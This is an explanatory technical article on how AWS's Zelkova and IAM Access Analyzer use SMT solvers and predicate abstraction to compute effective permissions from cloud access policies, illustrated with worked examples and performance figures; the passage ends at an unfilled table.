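# Automated reasoning over cloud access policies to compute effective permissions

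## What is an effective permission, and why is it hard to work out by reading policies?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out storage, computing and other services over the internet. They check each request to use those services against access policies, most of which their customers write. An effective permission is an access that the provider's authorization engine would grant after combining all the policies that apply. Customers care about these permissions, but working them out by reading the policies is harder than it looks. AWS's tool Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and searches for any request that they would grant but should not. Zelkova also drives Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer, a service for AWS customers.

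### What the engine knows about a request

The AWS service that receives a request first assembles a request context, which is all the information the authorization engine will have about that request. AWS's *Processing the request context* divides it into four parts. The principal is the user, role, account or service that makes the request. (A role is an identity without a permanent password or key. A permitted principal takes it on and receives temporary credentials.) The action is the operation, such as reading a file. The resource is what the action applies to, such as a file in a bucket, AWS's term for a storage container. The conditions cover the rest: network address, time of day, whether the user logged in with a second factor, and any labels an administrator has put on the principal.

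A policy can test only what the context contains. When someone uploads a file to S3, AWS's storage service, the context includes the encryption method but not the file's size or contents, according to AWS's *Can I do that with policy?*. Similarly, no access policy can forbid a user to open a firewall's port 22 to the whole internet, because the context for that action contains neither the port nor the address range. A value that the policy tests may also be missing from the context. If a policy allows an action only to principals with the department label "123", the allow has no effect for a principal with no department label.

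### Kinds of policy

A policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, allow or deny, and specifies the actions and resources it covers. It can also specify conditions and, in some policies, principals. AWS now has nine types of policy, which differ in where an administrator attaches them and in whether they grant access or only limit it. Suppose a university keeps its course files in S3, and the bucket cs240 belongs to a computer science course.

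- An identity-based policy goes on a user, group or role and grants access to that identity. A policy on the role "tas" could allow teaching assistants to read every file in cs240.
- A resource-based policy goes on a resource and specifies who may use it. A policy on the bucket could allow the role "students" to read the exam.
- A trust policy is the resource-based policy on a role, and it specifies who may take the role on. For "tas" it could list two graduate students.
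- A permissions boundary caps what one user's or role's identity-based policies can grant. If a student programmer's boundary allows only storage actions, an identity-based policy that allows all actions gives the programmer storage and nothing more.
- A service control policy (SCP) caps what principals in an organization's accounts can do. The university could use one to stop everybody in the department's account from deleting buckets.
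- A resource control policy (RCP) caps what anybody can do to resources in those accounts. The university could use one to refuse its files to every principal from outside.

SCPs and RCPs are the organization-level policies. Like permissions boundaries, they never grant permissions. A user whose boundary allows every action, but who has no other policy, can't do anything. The remaining types are narrower. For example, a session policy limits the permissions of a single temporary login.

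### The rule, and why no statement stands alone

AWS (2025) gives the basic rule. The engine denies every request by default, except those from the root user, the all-powerful login of an account. Any other request needs a matching allow. A matching deny in any policy overrides all allows. Where a boundary or an organization-level policy applies, it usually has to allow the request too.

The order of the statements makes no difference, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, point out. Their paper describes Zelkova, and it contains a small policy for the cs240 bucket with one broad allow and one narrow deny:

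| Effect | Who | Operation | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | anyone | read | everything in cs240 |
| Deny | students | read | Answer.pdf |

The author of such a policy presumably wants students to see the exam and not the answers. Going by the allow alone, a reviewer would conclude that the answers are open to students, which is false. Going by the deny alone, the reviewer would conclude that the answers are safe from students, and that is not quite true either. It takes both statements to decide each request:

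| Request | Allow matches? | Deny matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student reads Exam.pdf | yes | no | granted |
| A student reads Answer.pdf | yes | yes | denied |
| A teaching assistant reads Answer.pdf | yes | no | granted |
| An anonymous visitor reads Answer.pdf | yes | no | granted |

The mistake is in the last row. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* mentions that S3 is one of the few services that accept some requests without a login. The deny covers only requests made under the "students" identity, so a student can get the answers by logging out.

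A new allow statement never reduces access and a new deny statement never increases it, but how much either one changes depends on every other statement. An allow has no effect if a deny already blocks everything it would grant, and a deny has no effect if no statement allows the access it blocks. A reviewer therefore needs to check a new statement against all the others before approving it.

Even AWS, which runs the engine that evaluates these policies, leaves out some of their effects when it explains a short example. In AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025), a user called Carlos has a three-statement identity-based policy that gives him full access to a bucket named after him but denies him access to every S3 resource whose name matches \*log\*. AWS explains the deny as covering buckets with "log" in their names. But the pattern applies to the whole resource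 name, which for a file includes its path, so the deny also stops Carlos from saving blog-draft.txt in his own bucket. The bucket has its own policy, with a single statement that allows Carlos, and AWS says that only he can access the bucket. But within one account, as AWS explains on the same page, an allow in either the identity-based or the resource-based policy is enough, so a colleague whose identity-based policy allows all S3 actions on all buckets can access it too.

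### Three ways to check a policy

The simplest check is a search for suspicious text, such as a wildcard where the principal should be. Backes and colleagues report that some AWS customers wrote checks of this kind, and they show where such checks fail with two policies for a message queue. Both policies let any principal send a message on condition that its source is "mytopic", but they use different operators. With ArnEquals, a source must be present and must match. With ForAllValues:ArnEquals, the condition also holds when the request has no source, so anybody can write to the queue by leaving the source out. A search for wildcards wrongly flags the first policy along with the second. If the search ignores wildcards that come with a source condition, it wrongly passes the second along with the first. One can add a special rule for ForAllValues and for each other operator that causes trouble,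 but this amounts to rebuilding the meaning of the policy language piece by piece.

Simulation interprets a policy correctly because it runs a request through the evaluation logic, but each test covers only one request. Someone who tests the cs240 policy by requesting the answers as a student sees a denial, which doesn't show whether other requests are allowed. Testing every request is impractical, since an IPv4 address alone can take about 4.3 billion values. Backes and colleagues say that people who tried to enumerate all requests soon found it intractable. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) observed in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* that someone also has to know the right answer to each test.

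The alternative is to reason about all requests at once. One writes down a single question, for example whether any request exists that the cs240 policy grants and that comes from outside the university, and passes it to an SMT solver. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) A plain SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, strings or bit patterns. Bjørner (2016), in *Network Verification*, has a two-line illustration. Asked for numbers with x² + y² < 1 and xy > 0.1, the solver returns x = 1/8 and y = 7/8. Asked for x² + y² < 1 and xy > 1, it returns a proof that there are none. (The product xy can never exceed half of x² + y², so it stays below one half.)

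For access policies, the solver searches for values that make up a request. If it finds them, an administrator can examine a concrete case, such as an anonymous visitor reading Answer.pdf. If it shows that no such values exist, the result covers every request that the formula can describe, including those nobody would have thought to test. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on Amazon's technology blog All Things Distributed, makes this case for Zelkova, contrasting mathematical proof with "heuristics, pattern matching, or simulation". However, some string problems take a solver longer than any reasonable time limit. Zelkova returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the access is impossible, when its solvers run out of time or when a policy contains something it cannot translate.

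An analyzer's reliability depends on its soundness and precision. An analysis is sound if it reports every access that the policies allow, even if it also reports some that they deny. It is precise if it reports few accesses that the policies deny. An analyzer that reported every access as possible would be sound but useless, while one that reported nothing would avoid false alarms but miss every open bucket. Soundness matters more for security because one missed access can be enough for a breach, but precision still matters because people stop reading long lists of false alarms. When a solver can't determine whether an access is allowed, the analyzer has to list it as possible to stay sound, and some of these listings will be wrong.

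### From XACML to Zelkova

The first tools of this kind analyzed XACML, an XML-based standard language for access policies. In 2005 Fisler and colleagues presented Margrave, which turns a policy into a decision diagram, a branching graph that leads from each combination of attributes to permit, deny or "not applicable". Margrave could check a stated property or compare two versions of a policy and list every request whose outcome had changed. The comparison helps administrators who have never written down their requirements. On a university grading policy, Margrave found that a person who was both faculty and student could assign grades and receive them. *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) translates XACML into true-or-false formulas, and so can handle conditions that Margrave could not, such as age limits. One of its examples combines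 a voting policy with a policy that lets people see the results. Under the combined policy, a 17-year-old who has already voted can vote again by requesting the results at the same time. The method is not fully sound or precise. It limits the size of each set of values, and with text of fewer than six characters the solver cannot form the word "getresult" and misses this error. It also treats "under 18" and "under 21" as unrelated facts, so the solver may raise a false alarm about a person who is under 18 but not under 21.

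Microsoft put SMT solvers into daily use on a related problem, checking the rules by which routers and firewalls let network traffic through. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) describes SecGuru, a tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud that runs on the SMT solver Z3. Addresses and ports are numbers of fixed length, so each rule becomes a comparison of bit patterns. Azure's routers follow the first rule that matches, but its hypervisor packet filters work as AWS's engine does: a packet passes if some allow rule matches and no deny rule does. Engineers listed which traffic had to pass and which had to be blocked, and SecGuru checked each change against that list, which Microsoft says people had previously done in manual "what-if" reviews. Using these checks, Jayaraman and colleagues cut one old list of more than 3,000 rules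 to under 1,000 lines without a major outage. Cloud access policies are harder for a solver because they consist largely of text with wildcards, which has no fixed length. Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, applied SMT solving to AWS's policy language without limiting the length of the text, and AWS's services were already calling it millions of times a day.

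## How does a solver decide whether a policy allows a forbidden request?

Zelkova's formula for a policy is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants. A second formula expresses the rule that the policy should obey. The solver then looks for a request that makes the first formula true and the second false. If there is one, the policy breaks the rule.

### From policy to formula

A request has a principal p, an action a and a resource r, and the solver has to find values for these unknowns. Backes and colleagues build the formula for a policy in three layers. (The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".) The top layer is the rule that a request needs a matching allow and no matching deny:

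policy = (allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

Each allow or deny stands for one statement. A statement lists principals, actions and resources, and it matches a request if the request's values appear in all three lists and every condition holds:

statement = (p = p₁ ∨ p = p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (a = a₁ ∨ …) ∧ (r = r₁ ∨ …) ∧ condition₁ ∧ condition₂ ∧ …

A condition compares a key from the request context, such as the network address, with a list of values. Because a request may lack the key, Zelkova uses two unknowns for it. One is a true-or-false variable for whether the key exists, and the other is the key's value:

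condition = keyExists ∧ (key matches v₁ ∨ key matches v₂ ∨ …)

Without the variable keyExists, the formula could not distinguish a request that lacks a network address from one that has the right address. The solver can assign any value to an unknown, so it would fill in an address that passes.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies and determine which allows more. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with policies X and Y for the course bucket cs240. Y is the flawed policy described earlier: anyone can read every file, except that students can't read Answer.pdf. X is probably closer to what the course staff want. It allows students to read Exam.pdf and teaching assistants to read Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf, and it grants nothing else. S3's action for reading a file is getObject, so the formulas are:

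- X₀: a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = cs240/Exam.pdf
- X₁: a = getObject ∧ p = tas ∧ (r = cs240/Exam.pdf ∨ r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
- X: X₀ ∨ X₁
- Y₀: a = getObject ∧ r begins with cs240/
- Y₁: a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf
- Y: Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁

Y₀ doesn't mention p because the allow covers everyone.

Suppose an administrator is about to replace X with Y and wants to know whether anybody will lose access. Nobody will if X implies Y, written X ⇒ Y, which means that Y grants every request that X grants. The solver tries to refute this by looking for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. Such a request would have to satisfy X₀ or X₁, and it would also have to fail Y₀ or satisfy Y₁. That leaves four cases:

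| X grants it through | Y refuses it because | Why no request fits |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ (students, exam) | Y₀ fails | reading cs240/Exam.pdf always satisfies Y₀ |
| X₀ (students, exam) | Y₁ matches | r can't be both Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf |
| X₁ (assistants, both files) | Y₀ fails | both names begin with cs240/ |
| X₁ (assistants, both files) | Y₁ matches | p can't be both tas and students |

All four cases end in a contradiction, so X ⇒ Y holds for every possible request and nobody loses access.

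The administrator also wants to know whether anybody will gain access, so the solver looks for a request that satisfies Y ∧ ¬X. One solution is a student's request to read cs240/ClassRoster.pdf, and another is a stranger's request to read the answers. Either one is enough to show that Y does not imply X, so Y is strictly more permissive than X.

An SMT solver reasons much as one would with a table of cases, but without writing the table out. One part treats each comparison, such as p = tas, as a true-or-false variable and finds a combination of values that makes the whole formula true. Another part, which handles text and numbers, checks whether those values are consistent with each other. If the combination makes both p = tas and p = students true, the second part rejects it, and the first part never again tries a combination that makes both true. The search ends when a combination passes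 the check or when there are none left to try.

Zelkova can report whether one policy is less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable by running one search in each direction. The 2018 version gave users only this verdict, and returning the request the solver had found was still future work. Other work has adopted the two-way check, including *CloudSec* (2023), an independent framework for cloud policies, and *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), which uses the requests the solver finds to describe how two policies differ.

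### The queue that only looks restricted

The variable for a missing key captures the difference between the two message queue policies described earlier. Zelkova encodes the first policy's ArnEquals condition in the usual way:

sourceExists ∧ source = mytopic

The second policy's ForAllValues:ArnEquals condition becomes an if-then formula:

sourceExists ⇒ source = mytopic

Such a formula is true whenever its first half is false. The two policies therefore differ for only one kind of request:

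| Request | ArnEquals | ForAllValues:ArnEquals |
|---|---|---|
| source is mytopic | granted | granted |
| source is something else | denied | denied |
| no source | denied | granted |

Testing the second policy with one right source and one wrong one gives the expected results. But a solver searching for an allowed request from anywhere but mytopic finds one by setting sourceExists to false. It finds no such request for the first policy, because the formula requires the source to exist and to be mytopic. Zelkova's built-in check therefore marks the second queue as open to the world and the first as not.

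### Writing a requirement as a policy

Zelkova's users write their requirements in the policy language too, so they don't need to learn a separate specification language. Backes and colleagues call such a requirement a boundary policy. Users only compare policies with it and never attach it to anything. It is unrelated to a permissions boundary, which takes part in real access decisions.

Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own private network, vpc-111bbb222. The boundary policy has two statements:

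| Effect | Who | Operation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | anyone | getObject | request comes from vpc-111bbb222 |
| Allow | anyone | all other actions | none |

A bucket policy meets the requirement if it implies this boundary policy. The requirement is only about reading, so the second statement keeps a policy from failing the check just because it lets someone upload a file. Any counterexample then has to be a getObject request from outside the network. Y fails because strangers can read the exam from anywhere. X names the right people and files, but it also fails because it has no network condition, so a student can read the exam from home.

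This boundary policy is an upper bound, so a policy may grant no more than the boundary does. A policy that grants nothing passes every such check, so an organization that needs certain requests to succeed should also check a lower bound. For a lower bound, the boundary policy has to imply the policy under test. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, uses Zelkova to make sure that a new customer's policy includes the permissions the service needs.

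Zelkova can also test for public access by comparison. AWS gives the example of a customer who wants to keep one principal out of a bucket and writes a statement that allows everybody except that principal. The formula is:

(resource = test-bucket) ∧ (principal ≠ 11112222333)

An anonymous visitor satisfies the statement in the customer's bucket policy. Zelkova compares the policy with one that allows anonymous access, finds the customer's policy more permissive, and reports the bucket as public. After the customer replaces the statement with an explicit deny, the bucket passes the check.

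### Wildcards and address ranges

Resource names and actions in policies often contain wildcards, where \* stands for any number of characters and ? for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into statements about how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends.

| Pattern | Constraints |
|---|---|
| cs2\*/Exam\* | begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| \*240/\*Exam | contains "240/" and ends with "Exam" |
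| ab\*bc | begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| cs???/Exam\* | matches the regular expression cs.../Exam.\* |

The third pattern needs its extra clause to exclude the text "abc", which begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" but has only one b, while the pattern requires two.

This translation works for at most two \* wildcards. With a\*b\*c\*d, the constraints would require the text to begin with a, contain b and c, and end with d. The text "acbd" satisfies them but doesn't match the pattern, because its b and c are in the wrong order. For such patterns, and for any pattern with a ?, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation in which a dot stands for any one character and .\* for any number of them. It also uses them when a policy compares the same key both with and without regard to case. "Uploads" then becomes [uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS].

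Network addresses are simpler. An IPv4 address is a number of 32 bits, and a range such as 11.22.33.0/24 contains all addresses whose first 24 bits are those of 11.22.33.0. Zelkova sets the other eight bits to zero with a mask and compares the result:

ipExists ∧ (ip & 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0

The address 11.22.33.77 becomes 11.22.33.0 under the mask, so it passes. The mask for the wider range 11.22.0.0/16 keeps only the first 16 bits. Any address that passes the first test also passes the second, and a solver can prove this from the bits alone.

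Address ranges cause a different problem for the definition of "public". A policy that restricts requests by IP address is not more permissive than AWS's special policy, even if its ranges cover half the internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter definition, under which a policy is also public if it grants requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses, about 16.8 million. Statements that allow only a specific trusted account don't count towards the limit. However, SMT solvers are designed to find one solution rather than count them all, and Zelkova has to return an answer within three seconds.

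The way around this is to group addresses that the policy treats alike. In one example, a policy lets Alice connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, and a deny blocks 14.0.0.0/8. The ranges divide the relevant addresses into three groups:

| Group | Addresses | Can anyone get in? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | no |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | yes, Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 2²⁵ | yes, Bob |

A single formula tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. The total is about 50 million, so the policy is public. D'Antoni and colleagues tried two versions of this encoding on 700,000 policies, and the encoding took less than three seconds for 99.999% of them.

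### Why wildcards can make the search very hard

Backes and colleagues say that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The usual methods for solving PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time on the worst inputs.

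The proof is easier to follow for the database language SQL, which is the subject of *LIKE Patterns and Complexity* (Petersen, 2019). SQL's wildcards % and \_ work like \* and ? in access policies. It is easy to check whether a given text matches a pattern, but hard to find a text that meets many requirements at once. How hard depends on whether there are patterns the text must not match.

If the text only has to match patterns, the shortest solution is never longer than the patterns combined, because deleting a character that only %s cover leaves every match intact. A program could guess such a short text and check it quickly. In this case the problem is NP-complete, like plain SAT.

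Forbidden patterns remove this limit on length, and Petersen shows that they can describe the entire run of a computer. The text is a series of snapshots of the computer's memory, all of the same length. Since \_ stands for exactly one character, a pattern with the right number of them can link a memory cell in one snapshot to the same cell in the next. Such patterns can forbid every pair of snapshots in which a cell changes when it shouldn't or changes in the wrong way. Further patterns fix the first and last snapshots. The only text that avoids all the forbidden patterns is the record of a correct run that ends in acceptance, so no such text exists if the computer never accepts. A fairly short list of patterns can describe an exponentially long run.

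Petersen's construction can work with only forbidden patterns. An access policy can have the same form, with one statement that allows everything and a list of deny statements that contain the forbidden patterns. To decide whether such a policy grants any request, a solver has to work out whether the computer accepts. In *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes*, Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues (2021) found a similar jump in difficulty for finite automata, simple machines that read a text one character at a time and accept or reject it. Finding a text that several automata all accept is NP-complete for the simplest classes of automata, but becomes PSPACE-hard for the class that corresponds to combinations of required and forbidden wildcard patterns.

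Even small problems can defeat a solver. Backes and colleagues asked whether any text matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. A person can see that there is none, because the second pattern only drops the requirement that a "b" come right after the "a". Neither Z3 nor CVC4, another SMT solver, could answer. Both were built for a more general problem, in which equations can join several unknown texts together, and small changes to a formula could turn a quick answer into an endless search. A post on ahelwer.ca (2022) about using Z3 to compare roles in the access system Teleport describes the same "cliffs", although it notes that Z3's handling of text had improved a great deal since Zelkova's early days.

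To address this, AWS extended Z3 with Z3Automata, which turns each pattern into a finite automaton. It changes the automata for forbidden patterns to accept only strings that don't match, then combines all the automata into one that accepts only the solutions. If that automaton accepts nothing, there is no solution. The method always reaches an answer in principle, though the automata can become very large. Millions of customers already used AWS's policy language, so AWS could not change it to suit the solvers. The designers of a newer language had more freedom. *Cedar* (2024) describes how they chose its features so that the translation to SMT would be sound, complete and decidable, meaning a solver can always settle the question in principle.

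### How fast it was in 2018

Zelkova ran Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata in parallel and used whichever answer came first. On a random sample of one million policy questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and translate them. Backes and colleagues also counted which solver was fastest on two million checks, half of which had a solution:

| Outcome | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
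|---|---|---|---|
| No such request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| A request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3 won 96% of the time. Z3Automata never won when there was no solution. In those checks the simple constraints already contradicted each other, as p = tas and p = students do, so the solver could ignore the complicated patterns. When a solution exists, the solver has to satisfy every constraint, including the complicated ones. Z3Automata's 525 wins were a tiny share, but in many of those cases the other two solvers would never have finished, and with millions of checks a day such cases come up regularly. AWS has since changed which solvers it uses. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) lists Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5, and a solver called NFA2SAT.

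### Is all this necessary?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher at UCLA, had used an SMT solver to build a simplified version of Zelkova because some customers couldn't use the original directly. The talk's abstract doesn't give the argument in detail, but its conclusion can be tested against the examples above.

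The exam policies support it up to a point. X and Y mention only two principals, two files and one folder, so all the requests to read a file in cs240 fall into nine groups:

| Reader | Exam.pdf | Answer.pdf | Any other file in cs240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | X and Y | neither | only Y |
| Teaching assistants | X and Y | X and Y | only Y |
| Anyone else | only Y | only Y | only Y |

Both policies deny all other requests. Anyone can fill in this table by hand, and it is enough to compare the policies without a solver. Five cells contain "only Y", and none contain "only X".

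Many real policies seem to be about this simple. In *RELIA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied 506 policies from Huawei Cloud customers, written in a language that closely resembles AWS's. They grouped the possible values of each text into classes, where all the values in a class match the same patterns in the policy. For example, if a policy has the user name patterns fall25/\* and fall25/stu\*, there are three classes: names that begin with fall25/stu, other names that begin with fall25/, and all the rest. No text in the 506 policies needed more than 12 classes, and 97% of cases needed five or fewer.

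However, the table covers every possible request, so it is a formal guarantee, just as a solver's proof is. The small number of classes is a reason to doubt that a string solver is always necessary, but it doesn't justify checking only a few sample requests. Working out the classes takes care when patterns overlap, and Wang and colleagues use automata to do it for complicated patterns. A policy with few classes can also still be hard for a general solver. Z3 on its own failed to finish within three seconds on 26% of the real policies, although a combination of three solvers took less than 25 milliseconds for most of them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the text in the formulas with class numbers, the combination became faster in about 95% of cases, by a factor of eight on average. They also tested ten policies that developers had deliberately made extremely complex, including one with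 a longer version of the ab\*b\*b\*b pattern. Z3 solved one of the ten within ten seconds without the class numbers, and eight with them.

The queue is a stronger counterexample to Kaushik's view. Its policy has no difficult patterns, and a three-row table would be enough to check it. But someone has to think of the row for a missing source, and people who write test requests by hand tend to fill in all the usual fields. An exhaustive method includes that row automatically if it encodes the operator correctly.

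Stedi runs a platform on AWS that handles other companies' invoices, purchase orders and health benefit records, and it wanted to be sure that its own employees could not access this data. Its engineers already reviewed every change to the access policies with particular care, but Stedi wanted more certainty and the ability to prove the result to itself and its customers. Building a policy checker seems to have taken modest effort, since an intern designed and built it. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) explains how it works. According to Datadog Security Labs, the security company WithSecure released IAMSpy, another checker based on Zelkova's ideas, at the same conference where Kaushik spoke.

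Stedi's checker compares each role R with a test policy T, which might allow reading and writing every file. It runs two searches with Z3:

- If no request satisfies T ∧ ¬R, the role can do everything in T, and the checker normally labels it "allowed".
- If no request satisfies T ∧ R, the role can do nothing in T, and the checker normally labels it "prohibited".

If both searches find a request, the label is "inconclusive". In one run, Stedi expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but one role was inconclusive. It could perform every S3 action whose name begins with "Get" on any resource, but it could not write files. The two searches had established that the role could do only part of what T allows, namely reading files. Jeon and colleagues instead say that the analyzer had insufficient evidence for a definite decision. Separate test policies for reading and writing would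 have given a definite answer for each.

This supports another of Kaushik's points, that a proof is only as good as the specification. Kaushik also argued that comparing policies by how permissive they are makes broad specifications hard to write. The university's boundary policy has this problem because it restricts only getObject. If another action in its second statement also returned a file's contents, the check would let it through. Kaushik still encouraged the audience to adopt tools like Zelkova, with realistic expectations of what they would gain.

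Stedi's checker translates every wildcard into a regular expression, which is simpler than Zelkova's method but slower. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median time was 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds. More seriously, the 2023 version ignored conditions and resource-based policies, so it could not have found the open queue, which depends on both.

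## How does a yes-or-no check become a list of who has access?

Zelkova answers yes-or-no questions about a policy, but someone has to write them. For the university's boundary policy, an administrator had to realize that the network matters, express the requirement in the policy language, and add a second statement so that uploads would not fail the check. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues pointed out in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020) that this takes considerable technical skill. Ready-made checks help with common requirements, such as keeping buckets private, and some advanced users wrote their own queries, but most AWS customers will never write a specification. Those who do get only a yes or no, which doesn't tell them whether they asked the right question.

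AWS therefore changed the question from "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?". The answer is a list of findings, each describing a group of requests, and the user decides whether the access in each finding is intended. Users still have to know what access they want, but only well enough to recognize a mistake in the list.

A reviewer can also judge findings one at a time, unlike the policy's own statements. If the findings include every access the policy allows, a reviewer who approves each one has approved the whole policy.

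### Nine combinations

The 2020 paper's example is a policy that tests which network a request comes from and which organization (a group of AWS accounts managed together) the requester belongs to.

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | the network is vpc-a or vpc-b |
| Allow | the organization is o-2 |
| Deny | the network is vpc-b and the organization is not o-1 |

Predicate abstraction avoids testing every possible request by grouping values that the policy treats alike. A predicate is a test that a value either passes or fails. The program collects the values that the policy mentions and makes one predicate for each, plus one for everything else. Here that gives three predicates for the network and three for the organization, so there are nine combinations. One Zelkova query for each shows whether the policy allows any request of that kind:

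| Network | o-1 | o-2 | Other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | yes | yes | yes |
| vpc-b | yes | no | no |
| Other network | no | yes | no |

The policy allows five of the nine combinations. A list of those five would be sound and precise but longer than necessary. Every organization has access from vpc-a, so one finding could replace the three in the top row. The number of queries is a bigger problem because it multiplies with each field. A policy that mentions two values in each of six fields has 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

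### Splitting only where necessary

Stratified predicate abstraction starts with the broadest possible description and makes it more specific only when it has to. It keeps a queue of candidate findings and works through them as follows:

1. Put one candidate in the queue: any network, any organization.
2. Take the next candidate from the queue. Drop it if an accepted finding already covers it.
3. Ask Zelkova whether the policy allows any request that fits the candidate but none of its narrower versions.
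4. If so, accept the candidate as a finding.
5. If not, narrow the candidate by one step in one field, in every possible way, and add the results to the queue.
6. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the example, this takes six queries. "Other" again means any value that the policy doesn't mention.

| Candidate | Request that Zelkova looks for | Found? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| any network, any organization | other network, other organization | no | narrow it |
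| vpc-a, any organization | vpc-a, other organization | yes | finding |
| vpc-b, any organization | vpc-b, other organization | no | narrow it |
| any network, o-1 | other network, o-1 | no | narrow it |
| any network, o-2 | other network, o-2 | yes | finding |
| vpc-b, o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | yes | finding |

The other three combinations of a named network and a named organization need no query, because the findings for vpc-a and o-2 already cover them. The user sees three findings: anyone can get in from vpc-a, members of o-2 can get in, and members of o-1 can get in from vpc-b.

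When the answer in step 3 is "no", the algorithm doesn't miss any access, because every allowed request that fits the candidate also fits one of the narrower versions it adds to the queue. The queue also ensures that the algorithm tries a broad candidate before any narrower version of it, so it doesn't fill the list with findings that a broader, later one would cover.

AWS built this algorithm into IAM Access Analyzer, which it launched in December 2019. Users can archive findings about access they intended to allow. For other findings, Access Analyzer links to the policy so that the user can correct it. It then runs the analysis again and marks the finding as resolved. As AWS notes, the analyzer doesn't examine access logs, so a finding means that the policy allows access, whether or not anyone has used it.

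### What the list guarantees

Backes and colleagues prove three properties of the list. Let P be the set of requests that the policy allows, and let F₁, …, Fₙ be the sets of requests that the findings describe.

- Coverage means that P ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ, so every allowed request appears in some finding. This is soundness. The findings for vpc-a and o-2 alone would not cover the policy, because they leave out o-1's access from vpc-b.
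- A finding is irreducible if it contains at least one allowed request that none of its narrower versions contains. The finding for vpc-a is irreducible because a member of o-3 can get in from there, and neither "vpc-a and o-1" nor "vpc-a and o-2" includes that request.
- A list is minimal if removing any finding would reduce the set of requests that the list describes. A list with both "vpc-a" and "vpc-a and o-1" is not minimal, because the second adds nothing.

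The guarantee of minimality relies on a rule that any two predicates for the same field must either be nested, like a user within an account, or have no values in common. Suppose that a finding F is irreducible because it contains a request r that no narrower version of F contains, and that another finding G also contains r. In each field, the predicates of F and G both accept r's value, so one must contain the other. If G were narrower than F in some field, one could narrow F in that field without losing r, which contradicts the choice of r. So G is at least as broad as F in every field, and the algorithm would have accepted G first and dropped F. Accounts and address ranges follow the rule, but wildcard patterns may not. For example, cs2\* and \*Exam both match cs240/Exam, but neither contains the other.

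An irreducible finding must contain an allowed request that justifies its breadth, but it may also contain denied requests. For example, the finding for o-2 covers its members on any network, although the policy denies them access from vpc-b. An exact finding would be "o-2, except from vpc-b". AWS accepted this inaccuracy because it wanted every finding to be a simple positive statement, and exceptions would make the findings harder to judge.

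This kind of error is safe because a reviewer who approves the finding has approved slightly more than the policy allows. But it also means access can change while the list stays the same. Suppose somebody edits the deny statement so that it exempts o-2 as well as o-1. Members of o-2 can now get in from vpc-b, but the algorithm produces the same three findings. To check whether an edit changed access, a reviewer can compare the old and new policies themselves, in both directions.

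### How much work it saves

The savings depend on how a policy grants access, as the two exam policies for cs240 illustrate: X, which names its readers and files, and Y, which lets anyone read everything with one exception for students. With the reader and the file as the two fields, the algorithm would do the following:

| Policy | Possible findings | Queries | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and organizations | 9 | 6 | 3 |
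| X | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For Y, the algorithm first checks whether anyone other than students can read any file other than the answers. An anonymous visitor can read the exam, so the algorithm accepts "anyone can read any file" and stops. The list omits the deny statement, which is technically imprecise, but the warning is right because a student can get around the deny by logging out. X grants only specific files to specific readers, so every broad candidate fails and the algorithm must try all nine.

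To measure the savings on real policies, Backes and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use. They wanted difficult ones, so they discarded every policy with fewer than ten possible findings, which removed about 88% of the sample. The remaining 165 policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91.

| Measure | Result on the 165 policies |
|---|---|
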